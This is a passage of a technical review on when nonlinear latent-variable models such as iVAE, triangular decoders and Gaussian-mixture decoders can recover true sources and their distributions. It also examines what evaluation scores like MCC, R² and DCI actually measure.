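Perpendicularity alone cannot identify the sources when they may depend on one another. If the recordings themselves are taken as the sources, a decoder that returns its input unchanged has perpendicular columns and fits any data, so no data can refute the condition either. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) also requires each source to have a bounded range and every combination of values within those ranges to be possible, though some may be much rarer than others. The paper's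 example is altitude and temperature, which are correlated even though a heated room can exist on a mountain.

This requirement rules out the recordings as sources in the two-microphone room, because the second microphone must read 5.20 when the first reads its maximum of 8.66. The true voices occur in every combination, but their columns are not perpendicular. Neither the recordings nor the voices satisfy both conditions, so the theorem does not apply to that room.

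Where both conditions hold, the proof compares two models that fit the same data. It rescales every source to run from 0 to 1, so that each model's sources fill a cube. The map between the models carries one cube onto the other, so it also carries faces onto faces and edges onto edges. On each face, perpendicularity forces one axis of the first model to line up with an axis of the second, and at the corners all the axes line up. To extend this alignment to the interior, Simon and colleagues assume that any twisting of one model's axes against the other's already appears when the sources vary one at a time. The sources are then recovered up to reordering and an invertible function of each source. This result relies heavily on the last assumption, which they defend by arguing that an effect that appears only when several sources vary together would not belong to any of them.

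One study trained 720 invertible networks on synthetic data with three, six or nine sources. Half of the networks had a penalty on non-perpendicular effects. All the networks fitted the data about equally well, but the unpenalised ones consistently failed to recover the sources, while the penalised ones often came close to perfect recovery. Dependent sources were no harder to recover than independent ones. The data were constructed to satisfy the assumptions.

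A second experiment supports the idea that the usual VAE encoder, which gives each coordinate a separate uncertainty, favours coordinates with perpendicular effects. Simon and colleagues replaced that encoder with a more flexible one and kept the rest of the objective unchanged. On images of simple 3D shapes, the average score on one disentanglement metric fell from 0.53 to 0.18, though the original model's scores varied widely between runs.

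Simon and colleagues use perpendicularity to define a factor, not as a property to verify in a data set. The complete-combinations requirement does concern the data, and it can pick out unwanted coordinates. On a rectangular football pitch, a ball can have any horizontal position together with any vertical one, so the requirement favours those two coordinates over distance and direction from a corner. On the curved end of a running track, a runner can be in any lane at any point of the bend, but not at every combination of horizontal and vertical position. A method that relies on complete combinations would therefore return lane and angle, even if the user regards horizontal and vertical position as the true sources.

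This requirement also doesn't help much without a limit on the decoder. The four-step blend of two evenly spread voices fills the same square as the voices themselves, so the blended coordinates also occur in all combinations.

### Jumps in the density

If the decoder f can be any smooth invertible function with a smooth inverse, sudden jumps in the density of the latent sources z always survive in the data x. The density of x at a point equals the density of z at the matching point, divided by the factor by which f stretches volumes there. That factor varies smoothly, so if the density of z is three times as high on one side of a border as on the other, the density of x also jumps threefold at the matching border, however much f bends it.

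*On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) allows the sources to depend on one another, but assumes that each has at least one value at which the density jumps, whatever values the other sources take. In the space of the sources, these jumps form a grid parallel to the axes, which appears warped in the data. The learner looks for a smooth map that turns the warped grid back into one parallel to the axes. Under some further conditions on the grid, the recovered cells match the true ones, up to reordering the sources and reversing their direction.

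The sources are recovered only coarsely. If the car's distance runs from 0 to 4 metres and the density jumps at 0.5 and 2, the model learns only whether the car is in the near, middle or far band. An elementwise change preserves these bands. Under h(z) = 1 − exp(−z), the borders move to 0.39 and 0.86, and a car at 1 metre moves to 0.63, which is still in the middle band. Inside a cell, however, the learned coordinates may mix the sources, so a coordinate's exact value can depend on several sources even though its band depends on only one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call this identifiability of quantised factors, and it is weaker than disentanglement as defined earlier.

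This assumption is easier to check than most, because the jumps appear in the observed data. But we cannot distinguish a jump from a steep slope with a finite sample, or tell from the data whether the borders belong to the sources a user cares about.

### The objection about units

A source arguably has no distribution until someone chooses a scale for it, so a disentangled model with different marginals is not wrong. Simon and colleagues take this view when they accept elementwise changes because there is "no canonical choice of coordinate system". For example, if the pitches of a set of voices are spread evenly over the three octaves from 110 to 880 hertz, their distribution is flat when measured in octaves but lopsided when measured in hertz, with half the voices in the lowest 26% of the range. Both descriptions are correct, so pitch has no single true distribution.

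The objection is strong for sources with no accepted scale, such as the style of a drawing, but weaker for the distance of a car. Two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, so lengths have a scale that is fixed except for the unit, and changing from metres to feet doesn't change the shape of the distribution. In either unit, 13.5% of the cars are more than twice the average distance from the edge. On the uniform scale no car is, because the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. Someone who knows that the source is a distance can say that the uniform description is wrong, but that knowledge doesn't come from the pictures. Under linear mixing, doubling a source doubles its contribution to every recording, so the model itself sets the scale.

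Researchers can settle the matter formally by agreeing to report ranks because, as *Independent mechanism analysis* notes, any solution that meets its condition can be rewritten with uniform sources and still meet it. This convention, like setting every variance to one, affects anyone who uses the model. For example, moving the uniform coordinate halfway between its values for 0.5 and 2 metres puts the car at 0.99 metres rather than at the midpoint, 1.25 metres.

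How much calibration a user needs depends on the question. One picture of a car at exactly 4 metres is enough to find the share of cars more than 4 metres from the edge, because the user can count the pictures whose coordinate lies beyond that picture's, which gives 1.8%. Finding the average distance requires the whole function h.

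## What more is needed to recover the distributions as well?

With nonlinear mixing, disentanglement doesn't determine the scale of each source, because a nonlinear function h_i can transform the source and the decoder can undo the transformation. Fixing the scale requires an assumption that such a transformation would violate. Most researchers make an assumption about the sources' family of distributions. Others assume that the decoder responds to the sources in a regular way, or that some measurement of a source is right on average.

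### One road and two roads

The simplest assumption is that every source is Gaussian. An increasing function that maps one Gaussian distribution to another must send each quantile of the first to the same quantile of the second, and only an affine function does that. h_i can then only be a shift and a scaling, possibly with a change of sign.

With a single dataset, though, the assumption rules nothing out, because a nonlinear decoder can make any continuous source look Gaussian, as it did for the pictures of cars at exponentially distributed distances.

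Suppose a second set of pictures comes from another road, where the distances are exponential with a mean of 2 metres instead of 1, and the learner knows which road each picture shows. Only one scale, up to shifting, stretching and flipping, makes the first road's distances Gaussian. On that scale the second road's distances are skewed. The lowest 2.3% lie more than 2.37 below the median and the highest 2.3% lie more than 2.61 above it, whereas the two gaps would be equal for a Gaussian. No single scale makes both roads' distances Gaussian, so a learner with unlimited pictures could rule out the Gaussian model.

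The two roads also give the learner a handle on distance itself, through the ratio of their densities.

| Distance in metres | Density on road 1 | Density on road 2 | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.184 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.068 | 3.69 | 1.31 |

At any picture, the decoder multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio of the picture densities equals the ratio of the distance densities. The logarithm of this ratio rises by 0.5 per metre. A learner who knows that this logarithm is a straight-line function of distance can work out the distance, up to shift and scale, from the pictures and road labels alone.

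Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, call the log-ratio an attribute potential. They show that if two models fit the same labelled data, some map between their sources preserves this potential, and they trace several published results to this fact. They also consider a third road that nobody has photographed, where two models that agree on the first two roads may disagree unless the same equations between log-ratios extend to the third.

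### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem and colleagues built the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE, on observed labels of this kind. Their model assumes that the sources are independent once the label u is known, with the density

p(z | u) = ∏_i [Q_i(z_i) / Z_i(u)] · exp( Σ_j T_ij(z_i) λ_ij(u) ).

Statisticians call this form an exponential family. Each source has k functions T_ij, called sufficient statistics, and the label sets the weight λ_ij(u) on each. The factor Q_i does not depend on the label, and Z_i(u) makes the total probability one. For a Gaussian voice with mean μ and variance σ², the statistics are z and z², with weights μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

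The labels must also make the weights vary enough. With n sources, the theorem requires nk + 1 labels for which the nk differences λ(u_l) − λ(u_0) are linearly independent. For two voices whose means and variances both change, that means at least five different minutes. If two zero-mean Gaussian voices always had the same variance, even a thousand minutes would not be enough, because any rotation of the voices would fit every minute equally well. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that weights drawn independently at random satisfy the condition almost surely, but real labels may come with sources that rise and fall together.

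The proof generalises the calculation with two roads. Write the log-density of an observation under label u_l for two models that both fit, then subtract the same expression for u_0. The stretching factor and the Q_i cancel, which leaves one linear equation for each label. Solving the nk equations gives

T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c,

where z and z̃ are the two models' sources for the same observation, T(z) lists all nk statistics, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The weights are tied down too, since the differences between labels in the two models agree up to the transpose of A.

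At this stage A may still blend sources. If each source has at least two statistics, and the statistics and decoder are smooth enough, A can combine only statistics of the same source. If each source has one statistic, that statistic must not be monotone (always rising or always falling). The case T(z) = z², in which only the variances of zero-mean Gaussians change, shows why. Suppose z_1² were a weighted sum of z̃_1² and z̃_2² plus a constant. Since z_1² has a minimum, neither weight can be negative, and with two positive weights the sum would reach its minimum at a single point. But z_1² is minimal along the whole line z_1 = 0, so one of the weights must be zero.

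None of this fixes the scale, because the model also learns the statistics T. The distances on the two roads form an exponential family with the statistic z. On the uniform scale u = 1 − exp(−z), they have beta distributions with the statistic ln(1 − u), and if we exponentiate them instead, they have Pareto distributions with the logarithm as their statistic. All three descriptions fit both roads exactly. So the general form of the theorem gives disentanglement but does not recover the marginals, though Khemakhem and colleagues say the leftover functions may not matter in many applications.

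They also allow additive noise at the microphones or in the pixels, but they assume its distribution is known. The characteristic function of a noisy recording is the product of the clean recording's and the noise's, so one can divide the noise out. In linear mixtures with unknown noise, one could move Gaussian variance between the voices and the noise without changing the distribution of the recordings, and this ambiguity disappears here only because of the assumption.

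### Choosing the family

To train an iVAE, Khemakhem and colleagues choose a Gaussian family in which the label sets the mean and variance. For this family, Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020) prove in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)* that if the true and learned sources are both Gaussian for every label, each true source equals a learned one times a constant plus a shift.

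A few lines of algebra show how, once A no longer blends sources. Let w be the learned version of z. The statistics of z are then linear combinations of those of w:

z = aw + bw² + c
z² = dw + ew² + g.

Squaring the first equation produces a term b²w⁴. The second equation has no w⁴ term, so b must be zero, and z = aw + c. Sorrenson and colleagues report very similar results for other two-parameter families, including the gamma and beta distributions.

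The assumed family of distributions must be one that only affine functions preserve. The log-normal family, in which the logarithm of the variable is Gaussian, does not meet this condition because the square of a log-normal variable is also log-normal. If we assume that sizes are log-normal for every label, the data cannot distinguish an object's length from its area.

Sorrenson and colleagues also drop the assumption that the number of sources is known. Learned coordinates that match no true source must then carry only noise. In one test they drew two sources from five Gaussian clusters, added eight coordinates of weak noise and mixed all ten with a random invertible network. The network they trained, given the cluster labels, gave a large spread to exactly two coordinates. The theorem requires five clusters, but the result also held with three, so the variability condition is sufficient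 but not always necessary. When the clusters overlapped too little, the trained network tended to split one source into two or more coordinates.

On 240,000 images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the label, the same method found 22 informative coordinates. Eight affected the whole digit, for example by changing its slant or width, and 14 affected only parts of it. It is unclear whether the theorem applies to these coordinates, because nobody knows whether slant has a Gaussian distribution within each digit on any scale.

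Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on simulated data with up to five sources, each changing over 40 segments of 1,000 samples. With five sources, the average correlation between learned and true sources exceeded 0.95, while three VAEs that didn't use labels failed to recover the sources. The data again came from a family that the theory covers.

### Source distributions frozen in advance

Xi and Bloem-Reddy remove even the shift and scale ambiguity by fixing the source distribution for each label, which an iVAE normally learns along with the decoder.

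Suppose two Gaussian voices have variance one, and the model fixes their means at (0, 0) in the first minute, (1, 0) in the second and (0, 1) in the third. The log density ratio between the second and first minutes is z_1 − 0.5, and between the third and first it is z_2 − 0.5. Two decoders that fit the recordings must agree on both ratios at every instant, so they must agree on z_1 and z_2. For a family with K statistics in total, the general theorem needs K + 1 labels whose weights differ in K independent directions. It places no further restriction on the invertible decoder. Without the third minute, z_1 would still be determined, but the model could, for example, flip the sign of z_2 whenever z_1 is positive.

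The iVAE could not have separated these voices, because Khemakhem and colleagues proved that Gaussian sources are an exception when only their means shift. Rotating the sources also rotates their means, so a model that learns the means can learn the rotated ones instead. Holding the means fixed rules out this rotation.

Freezing the means makes the code unique but doesn't guarantee that it recovers the true voices. Suppose the voices' true means are (0.71, 0.71) in the second minute and (−0.71, 0.71) in the third. The model with frozen means still fits every recording perfectly, but its unique code is (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and (z_2 − z_1)/√2, each an equal blend of the two voices.

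Xi and Bloem-Reddy also allow a model to learn the source distributions first and freeze them partway through training. They recommend publishing the frozen values with the results so that another laboratory can reproduce the latent code. This lets laboratories agree on the code, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, but it doesn't establish that the sources are the real ones.

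### Triangular decoders

Xi and Bloem-Reddy obtain a unique code without labels by restricting the decoder to monotone triangular maps. In such a map, the first observation depends only on the first source, the second on the first two, and so on, and each observation increases with its newest source. Exactly one such map carries a given smooth distribution to another. Inverses and compositions of these maps have the same form, so the map from one fitted model's sources to another's does too. If the source distribution is fixed, this map must carry that distribution to itself, and the only monotone triangular map that does so is the identity. The theorem requires as many observations as sources and a source density that is positive everywhere.

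The two-microphone room with Gaussian voices of variance one shows how little this guarantees. If the model lists microphone 1 first, the only triangular decoder that fits is

x_1 = 3.61z̃_1
x_2 = 1.94z̃_1 + 1.11z̃_2.

When the first speaker is silent and the second voice is 1, the microphones record 3 and 1, and the unique code is (0.83, −0.55). If the model lists microphone 2 first, the unique code is instead (0.45, 0.89). The true values are (0, 1), and each coordinate in both models mixes the two voices.

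Darmois's construction of independent components works for any continuous data and is a triangular map. A triangular model with a fixed source distribution can therefore fit any continuous recordings, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model. Assuming a triangular map would be reasonable if one knew, for example, that the first microphone stood in a soundproof booth with the first speaker. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that if the source distribution is not fixed and the sources only have to be independent, the triangular model recovers them up to elementwise functions.

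### Gaussian mixtures and piecewise-affine decoders

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, assume that labels exist but the learner doesn't see them. In their model, the sources come from a mixture of J Gaussians, and the label is the component, picked at random, that they are drawn from. The learner doesn't know J either. The decoder is piecewise affine, which means that the space of sources divides into regions and, within each region, the decoder multiplies the sources by a matrix and adds a shift. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero, have this form.

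If the sources must follow a Gaussian mixture, a bend in a source can be detected. Suppose a standard Gaussian source z is replaced by one that equals z below zero and 2z above. A piecewise-affine decoder can undo the change and produce the same data. But the density of the new source drops from 0.40 to 0.20 at zero, and no mixture of nondegenerate Gaussians has a jump in its density. The values of such a mixture density on any small patch determine it everywhere. So if two models of the same data are both affine on some patch of it, their source distributions must agree up to an affine map.

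Kivva and colleagues prove a series of results based on this idea. Their weakest conditions determine the source distribution up to an affine map, and a stronger condition on the decoder determines the decoder up to an affine map as well. Adding a condition on the mixture reduces the affine map to reordering, scaling and shifting, which is full identification. A standard VAE with one Gaussian component and a ReLU decoder is a special case of the weaker results. In this case, the spiral map that prevented identification with unrestricted decoders is impossible, but ordinary rotations remain.

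These results hold for exact fits, and they are weaker in practice because the model is so flexible. Kivva and colleagues stress that their assumptions don't limit what the model can represent, because either a mixture with enough components or a large enough network can approximate any distribution. But this also means that very different models can closely fit the same data. For the car pictures, one model could use a mixture of many Gaussians to approximate the exponential distances, with a decoder that draws the car at the given distance. Another could use a single Gaussian, with a decoder whose thousands of small pieces approximate the curve needed to turn it into those distances. Both can fit the data arbitrarily closely, even though their sources differ by a strongly curved function. Which one training finds depends on the size of the network and the details of optimisation.

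### Breaking symmetries

In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) studies the same combination of Gaussian mixtures and piecewise-affine decoders, and describes identifiability as the removal of symmetries. An affine map is a symmetry of a mixture if it leaves the mixture unchanged. For example, a mixture of two Gaussians of equal width, centred at −1 and 1, has a mirror symmetry if their weights are equal, but not if the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. In Wu's account, the varying labels of an iVAE also work by breaking symmetries.

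Wu's theorems do not require the decoder to be continuous or invertible. For example, a decoder with one source might return z + 1 when z is negative and 2z otherwise. An observation of 0.5 could then come from z = −0.5 or z = 0.25, so it doesn't determine the source value. But observations below zero can come only from z + 1, so their density is the source density for z below −1, shifted by one. If the source is a Gaussian mixture, this part of its density determines the rest, including the part for positive z.

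If no two combinations of a mixture component and a decoder rule produce the same Gaussian, and the observations have a boundary at which exactly one rule starts or stops contributing, the data determine the source distribution up to an affine map. If every rule has such a boundary and the mixture has no affine symmetry, the data also determine the decoder. Recovering the individual source values additionally requires an invertible decoder. Narrowing the affine map to reordering, scaling and shifting requires a further condition, which includes independence of the sources within each mixture component. The learned model must also satisfy the condition about distinct Gaussians and, for this last result, the independence condition. The other conditions apply only to the true process, where nobody can check them directly.

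### Decoders that preserve lengths

The decoder can also fix the scale of the sources if equal steps in a source always change the observation by equal amounts. A decoder is a local isometry if every small step in the sources, from any point and in any direction, moves the observation by the length of that step. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube is an example, since distances along the paper do not change. If two such decoders produce the same observations, the map between their sources also preserves lengths, so it must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. If the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, Comon's theorem then leaves only their order, signs and shift undetermined.

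When a car slides sideways across a plain background, each centimetre of movement changes the picture by the same amount, so its position in metres satisfies the assumption up to a constant factor. The uniform scale does not, because moving u from 0 to 0.5 shifts the car by 0.69 metres and moving it from 0.5 to 0.99 shifts it by 3.9 metres. If the car drives away from the camera instead, a metre nearby changes the picture more than a metre far off, so distance is no longer the length-preserving coordinate.

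With a single source, a length-preserving decoder always exists, because the source can be defined as distance along the curve that the observations trace out. The data therefore cannot refute the assumption that the decoder preserves length. With two or more sources, the data can refute it, because the observations must then lie on a surface that can be flattened without stretching, such as a tube but not a sphere.

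For independent sources, Simon and colleagues require only that different sources move the observation in perpendicular directions, at any speed. They describe this condition as a local, nonlinear counterpart of PCA, which independence extends to ICA. Independent Gaussian sources of equal variance may still not be identifiable, because rotating them can preserve both independence and perpendicularity, for example when the decoder preserves lengths. Reparametrising each source separately also keeps the directions perpendicular, so the approach can separate sources without recovering their distributions. The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which concerns unrestricted decoders, although Simon and colleagues say it challenges that theorem.

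### Noise of unknown distribution

Most of these results assume either no noise or noise of a known distribution. This assumption can be relaxed when the sources are dependent over time. In the earlier single-microphone example, a source of variance 0.33 with noise of variance 0.5 was indistinguishable from a source of variance 0.83 without noise. If the source keeps the same value for two successive instants while the noise changes independently, the covariance between the two recordings equals the variance of the source, because the noise contributes nothing to it. With unlimited data, the estimated covariance is 0.33 in the first case and 0.83 in the second, which distinguishes them.

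*Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff, Lehéricy and colleagues, 2021) proves identifiability for a broad class of nonlinear models in which the sources have temporal or spatial structure and the noise has an arbitrary, unknown distribution. Removing the noise (deconvolution) yields the distribution of the clean observation f(z) but leaves the nonlinear problem unsolved. Cubing a source at every instant leaves it dependent over time and independent of the other sources, so such structure cannot fix the scale on which each source is measured unless the model also restricts the source distributions.

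*Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) allows noise that depends on the sources and enters through the nonlinear function. It builds on a theorem by Hu and Schennach (2008), which needs three groups of measurements that are independent once the sources are known. For example, three people could separately estimate the distance of each car. The measurements must vary enough with the sources, and different source values must lead to different measurements. Some known feature of one group's distribution, such as its mean or median, must also equal the true source value. The data then determine the joint distribution of sources and measurements.

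This last condition supplies the scale. If the first person's estimates are right on average at every distance, the recovered source is in metres. If that person always overestimates by 10%, the recovered distances are 10% too long, and the learner cannot detect this from the pictures and estimates. Because of the noise, the learner still cannot find the exact distance in any one picture, but it can work out how probable each distance is.

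Without that condition, Zheng and colleagues recover the sources only up to an invertible function of all of them together, which may mix them. They separate the sources by adding one of two other conditions. The first is that different sources affect sufficiently different sets of measurements. For example, a heart condition may affect blood pressure and heart rate, while a metabolic one affects glucose and cholesterol. The second is that an observed label changes the source distributions in enough ways, with at least 2n + 1 label values for n sources. Either condition recovers each source only up to an invertible function, so it can replace the condition about averages for separating the sources but not for recovering their distributions.

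Their application estimates national economic growth from alternative measurements, such as internet searches and the brightness of lights at night. Here, the choice of which measurement to trust on average would determine what a growth rate of 3% means.

### Convention or finding

Fixing a source distribution makes a claim about the world if some data could contradict it, and is a convention otherwise. With unlabelled data and an unrestricted decoder, no data could contradict it, so declaring each source uniform or Gaussian is only a convention. A histogram of the learned source then shows the distribution the researcher chose.

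With several labels, part of the choice of distributions can be tested. In the model with frozen means, each voice has variance one, and the mean of the first voice differs by one unit between the first two minutes. The best possible guess about which of these two minutes a single recording came from would then be right 69% of the time, and an invertible decoder cannot change this figure. If a classifier guessed right 90% of the time on real recordings, the frozen distributions would be wrong.

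Even a family that passes such a test does not determine the natural scale of a source. Suppose the distances were log-normal on every road. A Gaussian model would fit all the roads and return the logarithm of the distance, up to a shift and rescaling. The fit would show that one scale makes the distances on every road Gaussian, which is not possible for the exponential roads, but not that the car's position "is" its log-distance. To recover metres, one must know that the source is the exponential of the learned coordinate, or calibrate a few pictures by hand.

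Xi and Bloem-Reddy make the related, more general point that we can say a model has recovered the true sources only if we believe that the latent variables are real and that the model class contains the process that generated the data.

### Assumptions and what they recover

| Approach | Main assumptions | What an exact fit recovers | Source distributions recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iVAE (Khemakhem and colleagues) | Observed labels that change the weights enough, sources independent given the label, exponential family with learned statistics | Sources up to order and elementwise functions, if the statistics and decoder meet further conditions | No |
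| Gaussian iVAE (Sorrenson and colleagues) | The same, with Gaussian true and learned sources | Sources up to order, shift and scale, and their number | Yes, if the family is right |
| Frozen distributions (Xi and Bloem-Reddy) | K + 1 labels with source distributions fixed in advance | A unique code | Only if the frozen distributions are the true ones |
| Triangular decoder (Xi and Bloem-Reddy) | Triangular decoder and one fixed source distribution | A unique code | Only if both assumptions are true |
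| Mixtures with piecewise-affine decoders (Kivva and colleagues) | Hidden Gaussian mixture, piecewise-affine decoder | Source distribution up to an affine map, or up to order, shift and scale under stronger conditions | Yes, under the stronger conditions |
| Symmetry breaking (Wu) | The same kind of model, with no symmetry in the mixture and distinct boundaries in the decoder | Source distribution and decoder up to an affine map, and source values if the decoder is invertible | Yes, with a further condition for which sources are independent within each component |
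| Length-preserving decoder | Equal steps in the sources change the observation equally, sources independent, at most one Gaussian | Sources up to order, sign and shift | Yes |
| Structured nonlinear ICA (Hälvä and colleagues) | Sources with structure over time or space, noise of unknown distribution | Sources despite the noise | Not from the structure alone |
| Three groups of measurements (Zheng and colleagues) | Measurements independent given the sources, one of them right on average | Joint distribution of sources and measurements | Yes, on the scale of the trusted measurement |
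| The same without a trusted measurement (Zheng and colleagues) | Sources affect different measurements, or labels change their distributions | Sources up to order and elementwise functions | No |

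## What do the standard scores measure when the true sources are known?

To test how closely a trained encoder recovers the sources, researchers generate the data themselves, so they know the source values behind every observation. They pass the observations through the encoder and score its output against the true sources, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, which looks for sources that influence one another. MCC was the most common score, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and DCI in two. The choice of score can change a study's conclusions. In the VAE study by Locatello and colleagues, five of the six scores agreed on images of simple shapes, but only mildly on more realistic data.

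### Mean correlation coefficient

For d sources and d learned coordinates, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) takes three steps:

1. Compute the correlation between every source and every learned coordinate.
2. Pair each source with a different coordinate so that the absolute correlations of the pairs have the largest possible sum.
3. Average the absolute correlations of these pairs.

As a formula,

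MCC = (1/d) · max_π Σ_i |corr(z_i, ẑ_π(i))|,

where ẑ stands for the learned coordinates and π runs over all possible pairings.

The usual version of MCC uses the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. As *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) points out, shifting or rescaling a coordinate doesn't affect this correlation. The pairing removes the effect of order and the absolute value removes the effect of sign, so Pearson MCC is unaffected by exactly the changes that full identification allows. It equals 1 only if every coordinate is a straight-line function of its source.

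The Spearman version correlates ranks instead of raw values. It equals 1 whenever each coordinate always rises or always falls with its source, so no continuous elementwise reparametrisation can lower it, and it can't show whether the relationship is linear. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) reports this version, even though its theorem predicts a correlation of 1 or −1 for noise-free data.

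MCC is not always invariant to changes of the individual components, although *ICE-BeeM* describes it as invariant to any such change and gives squaring as an example. If a source is spread symmetrically around zero, its square falls as the source rises towards zero and rises afterwards, so both correlations are zero. MCC would therefore fail to detect success in the models mentioned earlier where the data determine only the square of each source. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) mentions the option of using the randomised dependence coefficient, which also detects such relationships. But Joshi and colleagues found that this variant gave the highest scores to random numbers.

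### Linear R² and DCI

To compute linear R², one predicts each source by the best weighted sum of all the learned coordinates plus a constant. Then

R² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error) / (variance of the source),

averaged over the sources. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. Since the regression can undo any invertible matrix, blending the sources linearly leaves R² at 1. A variant called weak MCC has the same purpose. It first finds the best linear map between the two sets of variables and then computes MCC.

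*Sparse Shift Autoencoders* recommends MCC for results that identify the sources up to order and scale, and R² for results that identify them up to multiplication by a matrix. It also treats MCC as the more conservative score, based on the mistaken claim that MCC never exceeds R². Squaring a correlation between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so R² can be lower than MCC, as an example below shows.

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three scores, disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I), together called DCI. To compute them, one trains a probe, a separate model that predicts each source from all the learned coordinates. The paper used a sparse linear regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. For each source, one records how much each coordinate contributes to the prediction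 and scales these importances to add up to one. This gives a table with a row for each coordinate and a column for each source.

D measures whether each coordinate matters for only one source. Dividing the i-th row by its total gives shares p_1, ..., p_d, and

D_i = 1 + Σ_k p_k log_d p_k.

A coordinate scores 1 if it is important for predicting only one source, and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. Disentanglement (D) is the average of these scores, weighted by the total importance of each coordinate. Completeness (C) applies the same calculation to each source's importance values across the coordinates, so it is high if the probe needs only one coordinate to predict each source. Informativeness (I) measures how accurately the probe predicts the sources, for example by R².

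D falls quickly when a coordinate mixes sources. With two sources, a coordinate that has 90% of its importance for one and 10% for the other has a D of only 0.53.

### Two representations and their scores

In the first example, two independent sources are each exponentially distributed with mean 1, like the car distances, and the model returns u = 1 − exp(−z) for each source z. In the second, the model rotates two independent Gaussian sources of variance 1 by 45 degrees.

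| Score | Exponential sources, each distorted | Gaussian sources, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson MCC | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Spearman MCC | 1 | 0.69 |
| Linear R² | 0.75 | 1 |
| D and C | 1 | 0 |
| I, linear probe | 0.75 | 1 |
| I, flexible probe | 1 | 1 |
| Each coordinate follows one source | Yes | No |
| Source distributions correct | No | Yes |

In the first example, the covariance between z and u is 0.25 and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.289, so the Pearson correlation is 0.87. The best straight-line prediction of the distance is 3u − 0.5, which gives 2.48 metres for a car that is 5 metres from the edge. In the second example, every coordinate has a correlation of 0.71 with every source, so every pairing gives the same MCC. That is the lowest MCC any rotation of two such sources can have, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean the model is 71% of the way to separating them.

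None of these scores measures whether a representation has the same distributions as the sources. Spearman MCC and D are perfect for the first representation, whose distributions are wrong, and poor for the second, whose distributions are right. Linear R² is perfect for the second because the sources are linear functions of its coordinates, and it would still be perfect if the sources were uniform and the rotation had changed their distributions.

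Both kinds of error lower Pearson MCC, so the score alone can't distinguish them. Rotating the Gaussian sources by 30 degrees instead of 45 would give a score of cos 30° = 0.87, the same as for the distorted exponential sources. The rotation entangles the sources but preserves their distributions, while the distortion only changes their distributions.

A Pearson MCC of exactly 1 implies that the learned distributions match the true ones up to sign, shift and scale. A score close to 1 guarantees less. If a source and its coordinate both have mean zero and variance one and a correlation r, their mean squared difference is 2(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.99, the root-mean-square difference is 0.14 standard deviations, so the two distributions must be similar. At 0.87 it is about 0.5, so they can have very different shapes.

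### Testing the distribution directly

When the true sources are known, comparing their distributions with those of the learned coordinates takes little extra work. After pairing each coordinate with a source, one flips the sign of any coordinate that correlates negatively with its source and standardizes every variable to mean zero and variance one. These steps remove only the differences that full identification allows, so any remaining difference between the marginal distributions of a source and its coordinate is an error.

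The Wasserstein-1 distance is one measure of the difference. For two samples of equal size, it is the average gap between values of the same rank. It is 0.38 standard deviations for the distorted exponential source and zero for the rotated Gaussian sources. The largest errors for the exponential source are among the highest values. The highest 1% of true distances start 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the highest 1% of learned values start only 1.7 above it.

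The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is another option. It uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, which is 0.21 here. With 1,000 values in each of two independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.06 only 5% of the time. This threshold is approximate because the mean and variance used for rescaling come from the same data.

*Concurrent Density Estimation with Wasserstein Autoencoders* (2023) runs similar checks on autoencoders trained to give their codes a chosen distribution. It compares the codes with that distribution using two-sample tests and marginal quantiles, and concludes that the two distributions differ. The same tests would work for comparing codes with true sources.

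If a theorem leaves more than the sources' order, sign, shift and scale undetermined, the comparison has to allow for that too. Wu measures the Wasserstein-1 distance between the joint distributions of two models' whitened sources after the best rotation or reflection. Wu proves that this distance must be small if the models' observations have nearly the same distribution and certain conditions hold with some margin.

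The distributions can match even when the sources are mixed, so a claim of full identification needs a separation score as well as a distribution test.

### What a perfect DCI proves

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) connect DCI to identifiability in *DCI-ES*. They prove that if D, C and I all equal 1 and there are as many coordinates as sources, then each coordinate is an invertible function of a different true source, which is disentanglement as defined earlier.

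The proof starts from the importance table, where D = 1 means that every row has a single nonzero entry and C = 1 means that every column does. Each column sums to one, so the nonzero entries are all ones, and the table matches sources to coordinates one to one. Since I = 1, the probe predicts each source exactly from its matched coordinate, so z_1, for example, is a function of one learned coordinate. Because the theorem assumes that the probe is invertible, this coordinate is also an invertible function of z_1.

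The proof requires that the probe not use a coordinate at all if its importance is zero. Some common measures of importance don't guarantee this, because a coordinate the probe uses can improve some predictions and worsen others, so that its average contribution is zero. Eastwood and colleagues warn that SAGE, the measure they use for neural-network probes, may have this problem. The importance measures built into random forests don't have it, but the theorem doesn't cover random forests because they aren't invertible.

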